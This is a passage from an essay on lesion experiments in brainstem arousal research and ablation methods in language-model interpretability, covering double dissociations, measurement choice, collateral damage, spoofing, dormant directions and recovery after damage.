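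The same subtraction applies to the midpontine cats. If the score is the share of time with an activated EEG, the effect of the tissue behind the cut is 37 − 78 = −41 percentage points. The effect is negative because losing that tissue increased activation.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out how much we can conclude from an ablation. It explains when a simple causal model, meaning a few variables with a rule for each, faithfully summarizes a complicated network. The model is faithful if interventions on it have counterparts in the network and the results match.

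Ablation is a special case that needs only three variables. X is the input, Y is the output, and Z is 1 if the researcher has ablated the part and 0 if not. X and Z both affect Y but not each other. The rule for Y is:

- If Z is 0, Y is whatever the intact network produces for X.
- If Z is 1 and X involves the concept under study, Y is a particular degraded answer.
- If Z is 1 and X does not involve the concept, Y is still whatever the intact network produces.

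If the concept is "dog", the degraded answers are wrong captions for pictures of dogs. The model fits exactly if the ablation makes those captions wrong and leaves all others unchanged.

This is a weak claim, because the model has no variable for the concept and so doesn't describe how the network represents a dog or what it does with the information. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies can determine whether a network uses a concept but not how. To learn how, a researcher needs a model with a variable for "dog present" between input and output. The researcher can test that model by copying activity from a run on a picture with a dog into a run on a picture without one, then checking whether the caption mentions a dog.

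The midbrain burns fit the three-variable model well. X is whatever is happening to the cat, Z is whether the midbrain is burned, and Y is the EEG. The model predicts a slow EEG when Z is 1, whether the tegmentum wakes the cortex, relays a signal from elsewhere or keeps some third region working.

### Whether necessity and sufficiency suit complex systems

In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay compares how logicians and biologists use "necessary" and "sufficient". In logic, being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor, without exception. Biologists have called one brainstem structure necessary and sufficient for the cries of mice, although a mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords to cry.

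When a study calls certain cells sufficient for a behaviour, readers can assume the animal had working lungs, but they can't assume what state the rest of its brain was in. Chemical messengers change how circuits respond, so stimulating the same cells may produce a behaviour in one experiment and not in another. Lindsay notes that the earliest studies of this kind dealt with simple invertebrate circuits only a synapse or two away from the behaviour. She argues that for anything more complicated, many conditions are sufficient only in combination. She also mentions a proposal to replace "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing", which is closer to what the experiments can show.

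Although a network researcher can specify every condition exactly, tests of sufficiency and necessity can still give opposite results for the same part. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two tests depend on different quantities. The effect of copying in a part's activity from another input depends on how much that activity differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating the part depends on how much it contributes on the current input.

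A toy network answers "yes" when the total of its three parts is above zero. On one question, each part adds −1, so the total is −3 and the answer is "no". On another, each part adds 3. Replacing one part's −1 with its 3 from the second question raises the first total to 1 and flips the answer, so any one part is enough to change the answer. Setting that part to zero instead gives −2, and the answer stays "no". Arousal research has a similar mismatch, since stimulating many regions can wake an animal even though the animal does not need those regions to stay awake.

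Perturbation experiments are still needed despite this objection. A recording may show that a region's activity rises whenever an animal wakes, but the region might only be responding to whatever woke it. If changing the region changes waking, the region is not merely responding. Fakhar and Hilgetag accept the slogan "no causation without manipulation" for this reason in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022). Lindsay also wants the experiments to continue, as a source of evidence for models of whole circuits.

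Fakhar and Hilgetag found that damaging one part at a time can mislead even in a tiny network, which they had trained to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing one neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, had little effect on the score. Removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more harm than any other single deletion. A researcher would therefore call the connection necessary but the neuron that contains it unnecessary. Fakhar and Hilgetag then deleted parts in many combinations and averaged each part's contribution into what game theorists call a Shapley value. They cite a similar warning from a study that disabled a microprocessor's transistors one by one.

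### What a double dissociation adds

A single lesion rarely shows that a deficit is specific to one task, because the impaired task may just be harder. Psychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task X but not Y, and damage to another impairs Y but not X. If X were impaired only because it is harder, no lesion should impair Y alone.

Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a well-known example of two patients with different reading deficits. KT could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Some psychologists inferred that reading uses two modules, one that looks up familiar words and one that applies spelling rules.

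Inferring two processes from a double dissociation assumes that each kind of damage affects one process and spares the other. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, thought that most psychologists would reject this assumption, and argued that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. They proposed a stricter test. If one process drives both tasks, the two scores may rise together, or one may fall as the other rises, but the direction of the relation should stay the same across conditions. A relation that reverses is better evidence of more than one process.

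Damage can also dissociate two tasks that share nearly all their machinery. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts. Each can eat what the other can't, but nobody has separate digestive systems for the two foods. A double dissociation can also arise from the different ways people compensate for injuries. Someone with an injured right hand can't write on a blackboard but can pick fruit with the left, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't pick fruit. Healthy people use their legs and right hand for both tasks.

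Differences in severity can also produce a false double dissociation. Suppose mild damage harms task X more, while heavy damage harms task Y more. A mildly injured patient will then do better on Y than on X, and a heavily injured one better on X than on Y, even if both tasks draw on a single resource. Such cases are recognisable because the mildly injured patient outscores the other on both tasks. Bullinaria excludes them as artefacts.

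Psychologists tested the inference on small trained networks long before language models existed. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to map written words to meanings. Deleting one set of connections mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and deleting another mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, although the network had no separate module for either. Bullinaria replied that this was more a difference in terminology than a counterexample. In his own simulations, networks that spread every task across all their units generally lost irregular words before regular ones, unless the irregular words were much more common.

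Researchers still make the old inference. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) ablated components of language models, matched the resulting errors to types of aphasia and concluded that the lesions isolate "discrete circuits" for distinct language functions. Huang's result suggests caution. The five heads that mattered for copying words seemed to matter less for arithmetic, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference, as did 27% in a larger repeat.

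Sleep and waking are not two separate tasks, because an animal that does more of one does less of the other. A cat that is awake for 90% of the day can be asleep for at most 10%. So although rostral brainstem lesions reduce waking and caudal lesions reduce sleep, this pattern only resembles a double dissociation. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) had a related problem when it compared how ablations damage a language model's reading and its writing. It withdrew one of its main statistics because a term shared by the two scores explained the result.

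The arousal literature contains something closer to a true double dissociation, between the EEG and behaviour. In the animals Jouvet cited, midbrain lesions impaired EEG activation but spared waking behaviour, and burns in the posterior hypothalamus did the reverse. If damage can remove either sign of waking without the other, neither sign alone is a reliable measure of waking.

### When the measure and the function come apart

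Atropine, a drug that blocks some of the receptors for acetylcholine, separates the two signs of arousal, EEG and behavior, without any lesion. Wikler (1952), in *Pharmacologic Dissociation of Behavior and EEG "Sleep Patterns" in Dogs*, recorded from 12 dogs with permanently implanted electrodes. Within half an hour of an atropine injection, their EEG showed the bursts and slow waves of natural sleep, but the dogs were so excited that Wikler had to restrain them to make the recording. Once released, they jumped off the table and went back to their quarters. Later they alternated between excitement and apparent sleep while the EEG pattern stayed the same.

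Bradley (1953), in *The effect of some drugs on the electrical activity of the brain*, found that atropine produced large, slow EEG waves in cats without changing their behaviour. Physostigmine, which strengthens the action of acetylcholine, produced the fast EEG of an alert cat without making the cats more alert. Grady and colleagues report that people on moderate doses of atropine also stay awake and can hold a conversation while their EEG slows, though they struggle with complex mental tasks. High doses cause drowsiness and coma.

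*Neuronal activity (c-Fos) delineating interactions of the cerebral cortex and basal ganglia* suggests that a slow EEG in rats reflects low activity in the cortex and doesn't always mean the animal is asleep. The study measured c-Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. Rats on atropine had a slow EEG but moved around more than usual. Their cortex contained as little c-Fos as in sleep, while several arousal regions below it, including the locus coeruleus, contained as much as in active waking.

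The measurement premise therefore fails when the EEG is the only measure, and this weakens some lesion results more than others. A slow EEG after a midbrain burn shows that the cortex has lost EEG activation, but not that the cat has lost wakefulness, because a lesion that only deprived the forebrain of acetylcholine might have much the same effect as atropine. Complete midbrain cuts are especially hard to interpret because they also abolish most of the behaviour that could show the cat was awake. The midpontine and raphe results are safer because they rest on behaviour as well as the EEG.

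The corresponding problem in a language model is that an ablation's measured effect can depend on the metric. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave several models sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", where the right continuation is "Tom". In one model, OLMoE, Xu ablated five heads that attend to the repeated name and appear to suppress it as an answer. Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right name was the model's top choice, rose by only 0.6 points from a baseline of 58.6%. But the gap between the model's scores for the two names fell from 3.95 to 0.95, which means the odds it gave the right name over the other fell from about 52 to 1 to less than 3 to 1.

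A researcher who measured only accuracy would have concluded that these heads do nothing for the task. Accuracy changes only when the model's top choice changes, so a large loss of confidence can leave it unaffected. It also can't show a deficit on a task the model already fails. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, although the probability of the right answer could still fall.

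Probability-based measures can also understate an ablation's effect. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports an ablation in the model Pythia 1B whose effect was 1.95 standard deviations when measured by overall prediction error but 52.5 when measured by the correct token's score. It recommends reporting both measures along with accuracy. The correct answer's score can mislead too, because part of a model may help by lowering the scores of wrong answers. For this reason, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the correct answer's score with the average score of all the options.

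As with atropine, the conclusion about a part depends on which measure the experimenter uses, but for a different reason. EEG and behaviour depend on partly separate systems, whereas accuracy and the gap between two names' scores are different summaries of the same list of output scores. A network researcher can compute every summary from a single run and see where they differ.

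## Damage beyond the intended target

The classic brainstem experiments often violated the first two premises, that the damage removes only the named part and that it leaves the rest undisturbed. Burns and cuts destroyed tissue outside the intended target, and some lesions also changed the animal's breathing, temperature or feeding, any of which can affect sleep. Neural networks have no bodies, but ablation can cause other kinds of unintended damage in them.

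### Fibres of passage

Neither Lindsley's burns nor Bremer's cuts could show whether the EEG slowed because cells at the site had died or because signals from neurons further back no longer got through.

In 1973, Jones, Jouvet and colleagues burned a large area of the brainstem in cats, including the central tegmental tract. Over the next two weeks the cats were awake less, some of them for only 8% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the loss of axons that carry noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus to the cortex. Grady and colleagues describe a narrower test in rats, using a toxin that destroys axons containing noradrenaline and related messengers. The cortex lost noradrenaline, and for a week the rats spent less time in active waking, some of them only 7% of the time. But they spent correspondingly more time in quiet waking, and they seemed normal when the experimenter stimulated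 them. Losing these axons made the rats less active without making them sleep more, so the burns in cats had probably reduced wakefulness by destroying something else. One candidate is the axons from the parabrachial nucleus, which run in the same tract.

The thalamus is a clearer case. Magoun's group had proposed that the brainstem wakes the cortex through the thalamus, and burns that destroyed most of a cat's thalamus did slow its EEG. Fuller and colleagues (2011) instead lesioned the thalamus in rats with ibotenic acid, which spares most passing axons. Only the outermost and rearmost remnants of the thalamus survived, yet the rats slept and woke for normal amounts of time. Their EEG was largely normal, except that it lacked spindles, the short rhythmic bursts typical of non-REM sleep. Fibre damage in the cats is an obvious candidate for explaining the different results, though the difference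 in species may also have contributed.

Neurologists have made a similar mistake with strokes. Grady and colleagues cite a study of patients left in stupor or coma by "thalamic" strokes that had also damaged the midbrain and pons. Patients with damage confined to the thalamus could still wake.

Cutting fibres does not always cause coma, however. A tiny injection of the anaesthetic pentobarbital into one spot in the rat's caudal midbrain tegmentum causes reversible coma. Injecting lidocaine or tetrodotoxin, which silence passing fibres as well as cells, into the same region does not, and destroying the region does not cause coma either. Pentobarbital must therefore do something other than shut down the cells in that spot and the fibres that pass through it.

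### Coma after parabrachial lesions

After ruling out the thalamus, Fuller and colleagues looked for another route to the cortex. Rats with large lesions of the basal forebrain did not respond to the experimenters, and their EEG showed monotonous waves slower than one per second. Their cortex contained little c-Fos, the marker of recent activity, even after continuous gentle handling. Fuller and colleagues then traced the inputs to the basal forebrain and found that many came from glutamate-releasing neurons in and beside the parabrachial nucleus. Lesions there had the same three effects. Damage to neighbouring structures, including the locus coeruleus and the dorsal raphe, did not reduce waking. They concluded that the pathway from the parabrachial region through the basal forebrain to the cortex may be critical for arousal.

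These were the orexin-saporin lesions that were less selective than intended. In *Brainstem Circuitry Regulating Phasic Activation of Trigeminal Motoneurons during REM Sleep*, a 2010 study from the same laboratory, Anaclet, Pedersen and colleagues explain how this can happen. The toxin is selective at a concentration of 0.05%, but at 0.1% it may also kill neurons with few or no orexin receptors, although the thalamus resists it even at very high concentrations. The stronger solution killed most or all of the neurons in three brainstem areas where they injected it.

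The result still improves on Lindsley's burns because orexin-saporin kills cell bodies, which makes severed fibres a much less likely explanation for the coma. The experiment could not show which of the cells mattered, because the parabrachial region contains several subdivisions with different connections.

Other experiments make even the regional claim uncertain. Researchers studying taste and breathing have destroyed the parabrachial nucleus on both sides many times, and Grady and colleagues found no reports of coma among those studies. Some of the lesions may have been smaller, and taste studies may have left out rats that never woke, but coma is hard to overlook. It is also unclear why Fuller's lesions had a much larger effect than other lesions in the same area.

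Deleting the gene that parabrachial neurons need to release glutamate had a much weaker effect than killing the neurons. Grady and colleagues call the deletion's effect on ordinary waking mild. *Neural Circuitry Underlying Waking Up to Hypercapnia* describes a stronger effect, with more sleep and a slower EEG, but neither paper describes coma. The simplest explanation is that the toxin killed cells that the gene deletion did not affect. However, the deletion also left the neurons alive and able to release other messengers, and it was done in mice, in which nobody had reported coma from a small lesion by 2022. Researchers have not agreed that the nucleus is unnecessary for wakefulness, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) call its inner part essential in the title of their paper, *Medial Parabrachial Nucleus Is Essential in Controlling Wakefulness in Rats*.

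Human evidence points to almost the same place. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* describes a comparison of brainstem lesions that did and did not cause coma. The region most closely associated with coma measured 2 cubic millimetres and lay just inward of the parabrachial nucleus. Because strokes destroy cells and fibres together, even a region this small could contain the cells that keep people awake, or it could be where those cells' axons run close together.

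### Temperature, breathing and hunger

A lesion that destroys only the intended cells can still mislead if losing them changes the body in a way that affects sleep. Jouvet's insomniac cats with raphe lesions may be an example. Decades later, geneticists bred mice with almost no serotonin neurons in the brain. Like Jouvet's cats, the mice were awake more than normal, and they were also cold because they could not produce enough heat.

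Buchanan and Richerson (2010), in *Central serotonin neurons are required for arousal to CO2*, found that the extra waking occurred only in cool surroundings, and attributed it to the mice moving about to keep warm. In cages at 33 °C, where mice don't need to produce extra heat, they slept and woke normally, although they still had no serotonin neurons. The drug that Jouvet gave his cats to block serotonin production also causes insomnia in mice at room temperature but not in the warm.

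This undermines the evidence that had made Jouvet's case persuasive. Sleep fell in proportion to brain serotonin, but that would also happen if serotonin loss impaired heat production and the cold kept the cats awake. Giving drugged cats the substance that the brain turns into serotonin restored their sleep, but it could have done that by restoring their body heat. The graded effect and the rescue therefore show that serotonin affects sleep, but not that it does so directly. The mouse result does not prove that Jouvet's cats were cold, and cats lose heat more slowly than mice, but his experiments cannot rule out the possibility.

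Other ways of removing serotonin have given different results. In *The effect of brain serotonin deficiency on breathing is magnified by age*, mice unable to make brain serotonin slept more in total and had more REM sleep. They also breathed too little during sleep, and their blood oxygen fell in REM sleep. Animals born without serotonin may develop abnormally or compensate for its absence. To avoid this, Iwasaki, Komiya and colleagues (2018), in *Ablation of Central Serotonergic Neurons Decreased REM Sleep and Attenuated Arousal Response*, used diphtheria toxin to selectively kill serotonin neurons in mice born with them. These mice had less REM sleep.

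Serotonin neurons also help to wake an animal when carbon dioxide builds up in its blood. *Role of serotonergic dorsal raphe neurons in hypercapnia-induced arousals* found that mice without serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe took longer to wake in response to carbon dioxide. A second experiment targeted the neighbouring median raphe and had a smaller effect, but the virus carrying the genetic tool leaked, and the dorsal raphe also lost about 20% of its serotonin neurons. A method that targets one type of cell may therefore still damage cells of that type outside the intended region.

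Disrupted breathing also makes the evidence for the rostral half of the map harder to interpret. In 1977, Jones and colleagues burned the dorsolateral pons in cats, and the cats fell into a coma that lasted 12 to 48 hours. At first they took only two or three breaths a minute. Grady and colleagues suggest that the burns damaged a centre that controls breathing, and that the resulting disturbance of blood gases may have contributed to the coma. That centre is the parabrachial region, which physiologists identified in the 1920s as the "pneumotaxic center".

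A more selective toxin would not solve this problem, because killing only the breathing neurons could still make an animal unresponsive. The experimenter would have to control the breathing instead, for example by ventilating the cats artificially and checking their blood gases. If they stayed comatose with normal blood gases, poor breathing could not explain the coma. The 33 °C cage controlled for temperature in the same way, removing the bodily disturbance while leaving the lesion in place.

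A less familiar possibility is that a lesion keeps animals awake by making them hungry. In the study by Anaclet and colleagues, rats with lesions in one part of the medulla lost about 40% of their body weight and spent more time actively awake than control rats during three-hour morning recordings. The lesion had impaired the control of the jaw muscles, and the weight loss suggested that the rats were eating less, although nobody had measured their food. Hungry animals may stay awake to look for food. A physiologist looking only at the sleep record might have reported a new sleep-promoting site in the caudal brainstem. Mice that lost only glutamate release in the same area weighed 16% less than controls and showed no change in sleep and waking.

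### Diaschisis

Damage can also disturb healthy tissue far from the lesion, an effect the neurologist Constantin von Monakow named diaschisis in 1914. A region that suddenly loses much of its input may become less active or respond abnormally, even though its own cells are uninjured. After a stroke in one half of the cerebrum, for instance, blood flow and metabolism often fall in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which has a separate blood supply. Diaschisis spreads along neural connections, unlike swelling, which presses on nearby tissue.

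When a lesion in one region temporarily impairs a function that belongs to another, researchers can at least say how that distant disturbance differs from the loss of the lesioned region's own function. The difference is hard even to state for arousal, because a region that maintains waking is supposed to change the state of distant tissue. A cortex that has lost its inputs and receives no stimulation produces slow waves resembling those of sleep. The slow EEG after a midbrain burn could therefore mean that the burned tissue specifically kept the cortex awake, or that it supplied a large share of the cortex's input, for whatever purpose, and any cortex short of input slows down.

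The older experiments give some reason to prefer the first account. Lindsley's burns at the sides of the midbrain removed much sensory input without slowing the EEG. The midpontine cut removed even more and made the cortex more active than normal, so a lesion's effect cannot depend only on how much input it removes.

The speed of the damage may also matter. Grady and colleagues note that most reports of coma come from sudden lesions, while slower toxin and genetic methods usually produce milder deficits. This would make sense if the shock of abrupt disconnection caused part of the coma. Fuller's rats don't fit this explanation, because their lesions came from a toxin, yet those with basal forebrain damage became comatose, and only after a week.

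### What replaces the missing activity

Dead neurons send no signal, but an ablated part must still pass on some number. If *a(x)* is the part's normal output on input *x*, the three common replacements are:

- Zero ablation: *a′(x) = 0*
- Mean ablation: *a′(x) = the average of a(z) over many inputs z*
- Resample ablation: *a′(x) = a(z)*, where *z* is a different input drawn at random

Suppose a unit outputs 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. Zero ablation sends the later layers 0, which is far from either normal value. Mean ablation sends them 5, which is closer, but the unit never produces that value either. Resample ablation sends them 4 or 6, which the unit does produce, but half the time the value is wrong for the input. All three methods remove the unit's information about the input, but they can harm the network's performance by different amounts.

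For the ablation of a direction, let *h* be the list of activations and *d* the direction, scaled to length 1. The reading along *d* is *h·d*, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the ablation subtracts that much of *d*:

*h′ = h − (h·d)d*

If *h* = (2, 1) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8), the reading along *d* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from *h* leaves *h′* = (0.8, −0.6). The new reading along *d* is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the ablation has worked.

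### Features that overlap

The same ablation also damages a feature that the researcher did not target. Suppose the network reads a second feature along (1, 0), which is just the first activation. The ablation lowers this feature's value from 2 to 0.8. If a task depends on the second feature, performance on that task will drop, and the researcher may conclude that the task uses the first feature.

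The collateral loss is the reading along *d* multiplied by the overlap between the two directions, here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Perpendicular directions have no overlap, so ablating one doesn't change the reading along the other. This is why ablation caused no collateral loss in the toy network with directions for formality and tense. In a large model, two directions chosen at random are close to perpendicular. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a typical overlap of about 0.03 for the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small. But features related in meaning may overlap far more, and researchers most need to tell those features apart.

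Subtracting the whole reading can also remove more than the test requires. If the average reading along *d* is 1.5, the researcher can set the reading to 1.5 instead of zero. The activity then becomes (1.7, 0.6), and the second feature falls only from 2 to 1.7. The reading along *d* still gives the later layers no information about the particular input.

Ablating single units usually does more collateral damage, because neurons often play several roles. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) trace this point about neurons' multiple roles to work from 1986. In the example, setting the first activation to zero gives (0, 1), which removes the second feature and cuts the reading along *d* from 2 to 0.8.

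Ablation most closely resembles the brainstem lesions in the unintended damage it causes. The burned area of the midbrain contained axons from other systems, and an ablated unit also carries signals for other features. In both cases, the researcher labels the damage as the loss of one system or feature, although others were affected too. Ibotenic acid and directional ablation both reduce this problem by sparing some of the axons or signals that pass through the target. However, a network researcher who knows the other features' directions can calculate the collateral loss before ablating, while an arousal researcher has to slice the brain afterwards to see it.

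### Activity that training never produced

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the harm from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information that the part supplied, and spoofing, the harm from false information in the replacement value. Suppose one attention head signals which of two names in a sentence appears twice. Replacing its output with a value from another sentence may point to the wrong name, which is worse than giving no signal. The false signal can also contradict the outputs of other heads. Later layers then receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training, so they have not learned to handle it.

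Only deletion says anything about what the part normally contributes. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the part's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

*a\* = the constant a that gives the lowest average loss when a replaces a(x)*

The loss here measures how much the ablated model's predictions differ from the intact model's. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement's average loss is an average over the constants it draws, so it cannot be lower than the best constant's. Zero, mean and resample ablation remove the same information as the best constant does, so any extra loss they cause must come from spoofing. There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it step by step.

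They tested the method on GPT-2 small with the kind of two-name sentences that Xu used. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation raised the loss 33.0% as much as mean ablation did, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. So if zeroing a typical component raised the loss by 1, about 0.89 of that increase came from using zero as the replacement value. Even the remaining 0.11 may include some spoofing, since there may be no constant that has a neutral effect on the later layers.

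Zeroing exaggerates the importance of some parts more than others, which changes their ranking. Li and Janson compared each method with a more careful one that takes the replacement value from a nearly identical sentence with different names. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking, optimal ablation scored 0.907 and zero ablation 0.590. A researcher who zeroes parts to find where a task is located may well pick out different parts than they would with the more careful method.

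Spoofing resembles diaschisis because in both, intact parts behave abnormally after losing their usual input. But diaschisis often fades as the brain adjusts, whereas a network with fixed weights always responds the same way to the same abnormal input.

Optimal ablation also misses any steady support that a part provides. If a part always outputs the same value, the best constant to replace it with is that value, so the measured effect is zero even if the model collapses without the part. This matters for any comparison with arousal because steady support may be much of what the upper brainstem provides. The equivalent operation on a cat would be to sever the brainstem and then stimulate the forebrain at a constant rate. In a similar experiment, according to Grady and colleagues, electrical stimulation of the basal forebrain activated the EEG of comatose cats with midbrain cuts. In that condition,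 the brainstem might look unimportant for the EEG. Zero ablation is therefore a better model of a lesion, although optimal ablation is a better test of the information that a part supplies to the rest of the network.

### Dormant directions

Unfamiliar activity can exaggerate a part's role, and Makelov and colleagues showed that it can also create a role for a direction that normally has none. They were studying activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another. A toy network shows the problem. It turns an input *x* into three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output always equals the input.

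Only the third unit contributes to the output in a normal run. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0 in a normal run. The direction halfway between these two units is the unit vector (1, 1, 0)/√2. With an input of 4, the activations are (4, 0, 4). Replacing the component along this direction with its value from a run on 10 changes the activations to (7, 3, 4), and the output becomes 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. The direction seems to carry the input, although neither of its two units normally contributes to the output. The patch has this effect because it transfers some of the first unit's variation to the second unit, which does affect the output when it isn't 0.

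The same arithmetic applies to ablation. Removing the direction from (4, 0, 4) leaves (2, −2, 4), and the output becomes 2 × (−2) + 4 = 0. The ablation abolishes the network's entire function by pushing a unit that is otherwise always silent to −2.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of two-name sentences. They searched an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, and trained a direction so that patching it would change the model's answer. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer strengthened the preference by 8%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, reducing the preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after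 it. (A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.) They still found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random numbers.

They also found such directions for factual recall in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Patching one could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They argue that this explains Hase's finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers where tracing does not locate it. The edit may activate a dormant path instead of rewriting a stored fact.

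Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that what it describes is how networks spread information over many units, which a good method should find. They also argue that the test for illusions would rule out directions that everyone accepts. In the toy network, for example, the third unit is clearly the right answer, but part of its direction lies along combinations of activity that cannot change the output. They calculate that removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect.

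That calculation depends on a choice of scale. Wu and colleagues use what remains of the direction at its actual length, which is less than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, restores the full effect. But rescaling also restores the misleading direction's full effect, so the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in the toy network on either scale. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in that network, because rotating the axes swaps the two directions' roles.

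Wu and colleagues also object that the effect in GPT-2 small is too small. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several parts usually share a task, so one part can matter without changing the answer on its own. This seems fair, but it does not show that the model normally uses this layer for the task. If the layer normally supplied the information later layers use to choose a name, patching all of it should have weakened the right answer at least somewhat. The remaining possibility is that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel out, and that patching one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely to be true of every layer where such directions turn up. Even if the signals do cancel out, the layer's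 normal net contribution would be close to zero.

Researchers have continued to worry about abnormal activity since the argument over what to call it ended. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites Makelov and colleagues, and Huang's 2026 warning about zeroed heads concerns the same problem. Researchers can check a claim about location by patching or ablating the whole component as well as the direction, and by testing whether the altered activity stays within the range of normal runs.

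### Damage without a body

Networks have no blood supply, swelling or body temperature, so an ablation cannot act through any of them. Within a single pass, it also cannot change what earlier layers compute. If removing a head lowers a score, it does so entirely through later layers, where a researcher can record every value, whereas Jones could not record every effect of a lesion in a cat that was barely breathing.

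Biological damage is also rarely all-or-nothing. In *Built to Last*, Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018) simulated the part of a moth's nervous system that handles smell. They compared deleting neurons with a common injury in which swellings along the axons block only some of the signals, and found that the two had different effects downstream. They also found that damage to inhibitory neurons partly cancelled the effect of damage to the excitatory neurons beside them. Collateral damage can therefore hide a deficit as well as cause one, and a burn that destroys several types of cell may make each type look less important than it is.

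Ablation can affect a language model indirectly in one way that resembles the effects of temperature and breathing in animals. A model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If an ablation changes the first word of an answer, every later word depends on the altered text as well as on the missing part. An early error may then lead to a wrong conclusion, even if the ablated head plays no part in the later steps. A researcher can remove this effect by giving the ablated model the intact model's answer and scoring its prediction of each next token. The 33 °C cage was a similar control, because it kept the mice warm without restoring their serotonin.

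## Recovery and compensation after damage

Many cats with brainstem lesions recovered. Even the coma that followed burns in the dorsolateral pons lasted no more than two days. A physiologist who tests a cat the day after surgery may conclude that the damaged tissue is essential for waking, but may decide that it isn't after testing the same cat a month later. The later conclusion assumes that no other part of the brain has taken over the lost function.

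Compensation is a change in the undamaged parts of a system that reduces the deficit. Artificial neural networks also compensate, sometimes within a single forward pass and without any change to their weights. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Four processes behind recovery

The simplest reason for a deficit to fade is that healthy tissue recovers from surgical shock, the disturbance an operation causes through swelling and diaschisis. In that case, the function may never have depended on the destroyed cells.

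Connections in the remaining tissue can also change over days or weeks, through new growth or practice, until the animal has relearned the function. A backup part that previously contributed little to the function may start to perform it, or the animal may reach the same goal with a different strategy.

*Reversible Disturbances of Function Following Cortical Insult* (Forgays, 1950) illustrates the difference between a standby part and a new strategy. In its example, a person who uses a screwdriver with the right hand suffers an injury to the cortex that controls that hand. If other brain tissue begins to produce the same muscle contractions, a standby part has become active, whereas if the person turns the screwdriver with different muscles or the left hand, the strategy has changed.

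The speed of recovery is a clue to which process caused it. Slow improvement with practice suggests relearning, and sudden improvement long after the injury suggests that shock has passed. But a change of strategy can be immediate. Forgays describes patients who lost half their visual field and immediately began to shift their gaze so that images of objects fell on a healthy part of the retina. Many did not realise they had lost any vision.

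New growth is unlikely to explain recovery after an experimenter cuts long axons in a mammal's brain or spinal cord. In 1947 Brown and McCouch found that axons in the cut spinal cords of cats and dogs did grow, but fast-growing connective tissue deflected them from their paths.

An experimenter can test whether a backup part has taken over by destroying it too and seeing whether the deficit returns. Fritsch and Hitzig tried this in 1870 with dogs that had lost the motor cortex on one side and recovered from the resulting paralysis. They suspected that the motor cortex on the other side had taken over, but removing it did not bring back the original paralysis.

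In a similar experiment in 1922, Karl Lashley removed the visual cortex of rats that had learned to tell light from dark, and they lost the skill. He retrained them and then removed different areas of the remaining cortex from different rats, so that together the lesions covered all of it. None lost the skill again. Forgays points out that structures below the cortex could still have taken over.

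### Waking after a complete midbrain cut

Bremer recorded the slow EEG soon after transecting the midbrain. Jaime Villablanca and others later kept transected animals alive for much longer. Some of these animals regained EEG activation and daily rhythms over the next month, and Grady and colleagues compare this with the course of patients who survive a coma-causing stroke in the same region. Rats recover faster, and most of those with a midbrain cut had the full cycle back from the second day.

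The cut in these animals was complete and severed axons rarely grow back to their targets, so the returning EEG activation must have come from the forebrain itself, perhaps with help from chemical signals in the blood. EEG activation therefore does not strictly require the brainstem behind the cut.

Recovery of EEG activation in the isolated forebrain does not show how much the brainstem contributes in an intact cat. The forebrain may always have been able to activate its own EEG but needed time to recover from the shock of disconnection, or it may have acquired the ability during the month after surgery. In rats, recovery by the second day leaves little time for new growth, which favours the first explanation. A month is long enough for either process, so the cat results are harder to interpret.

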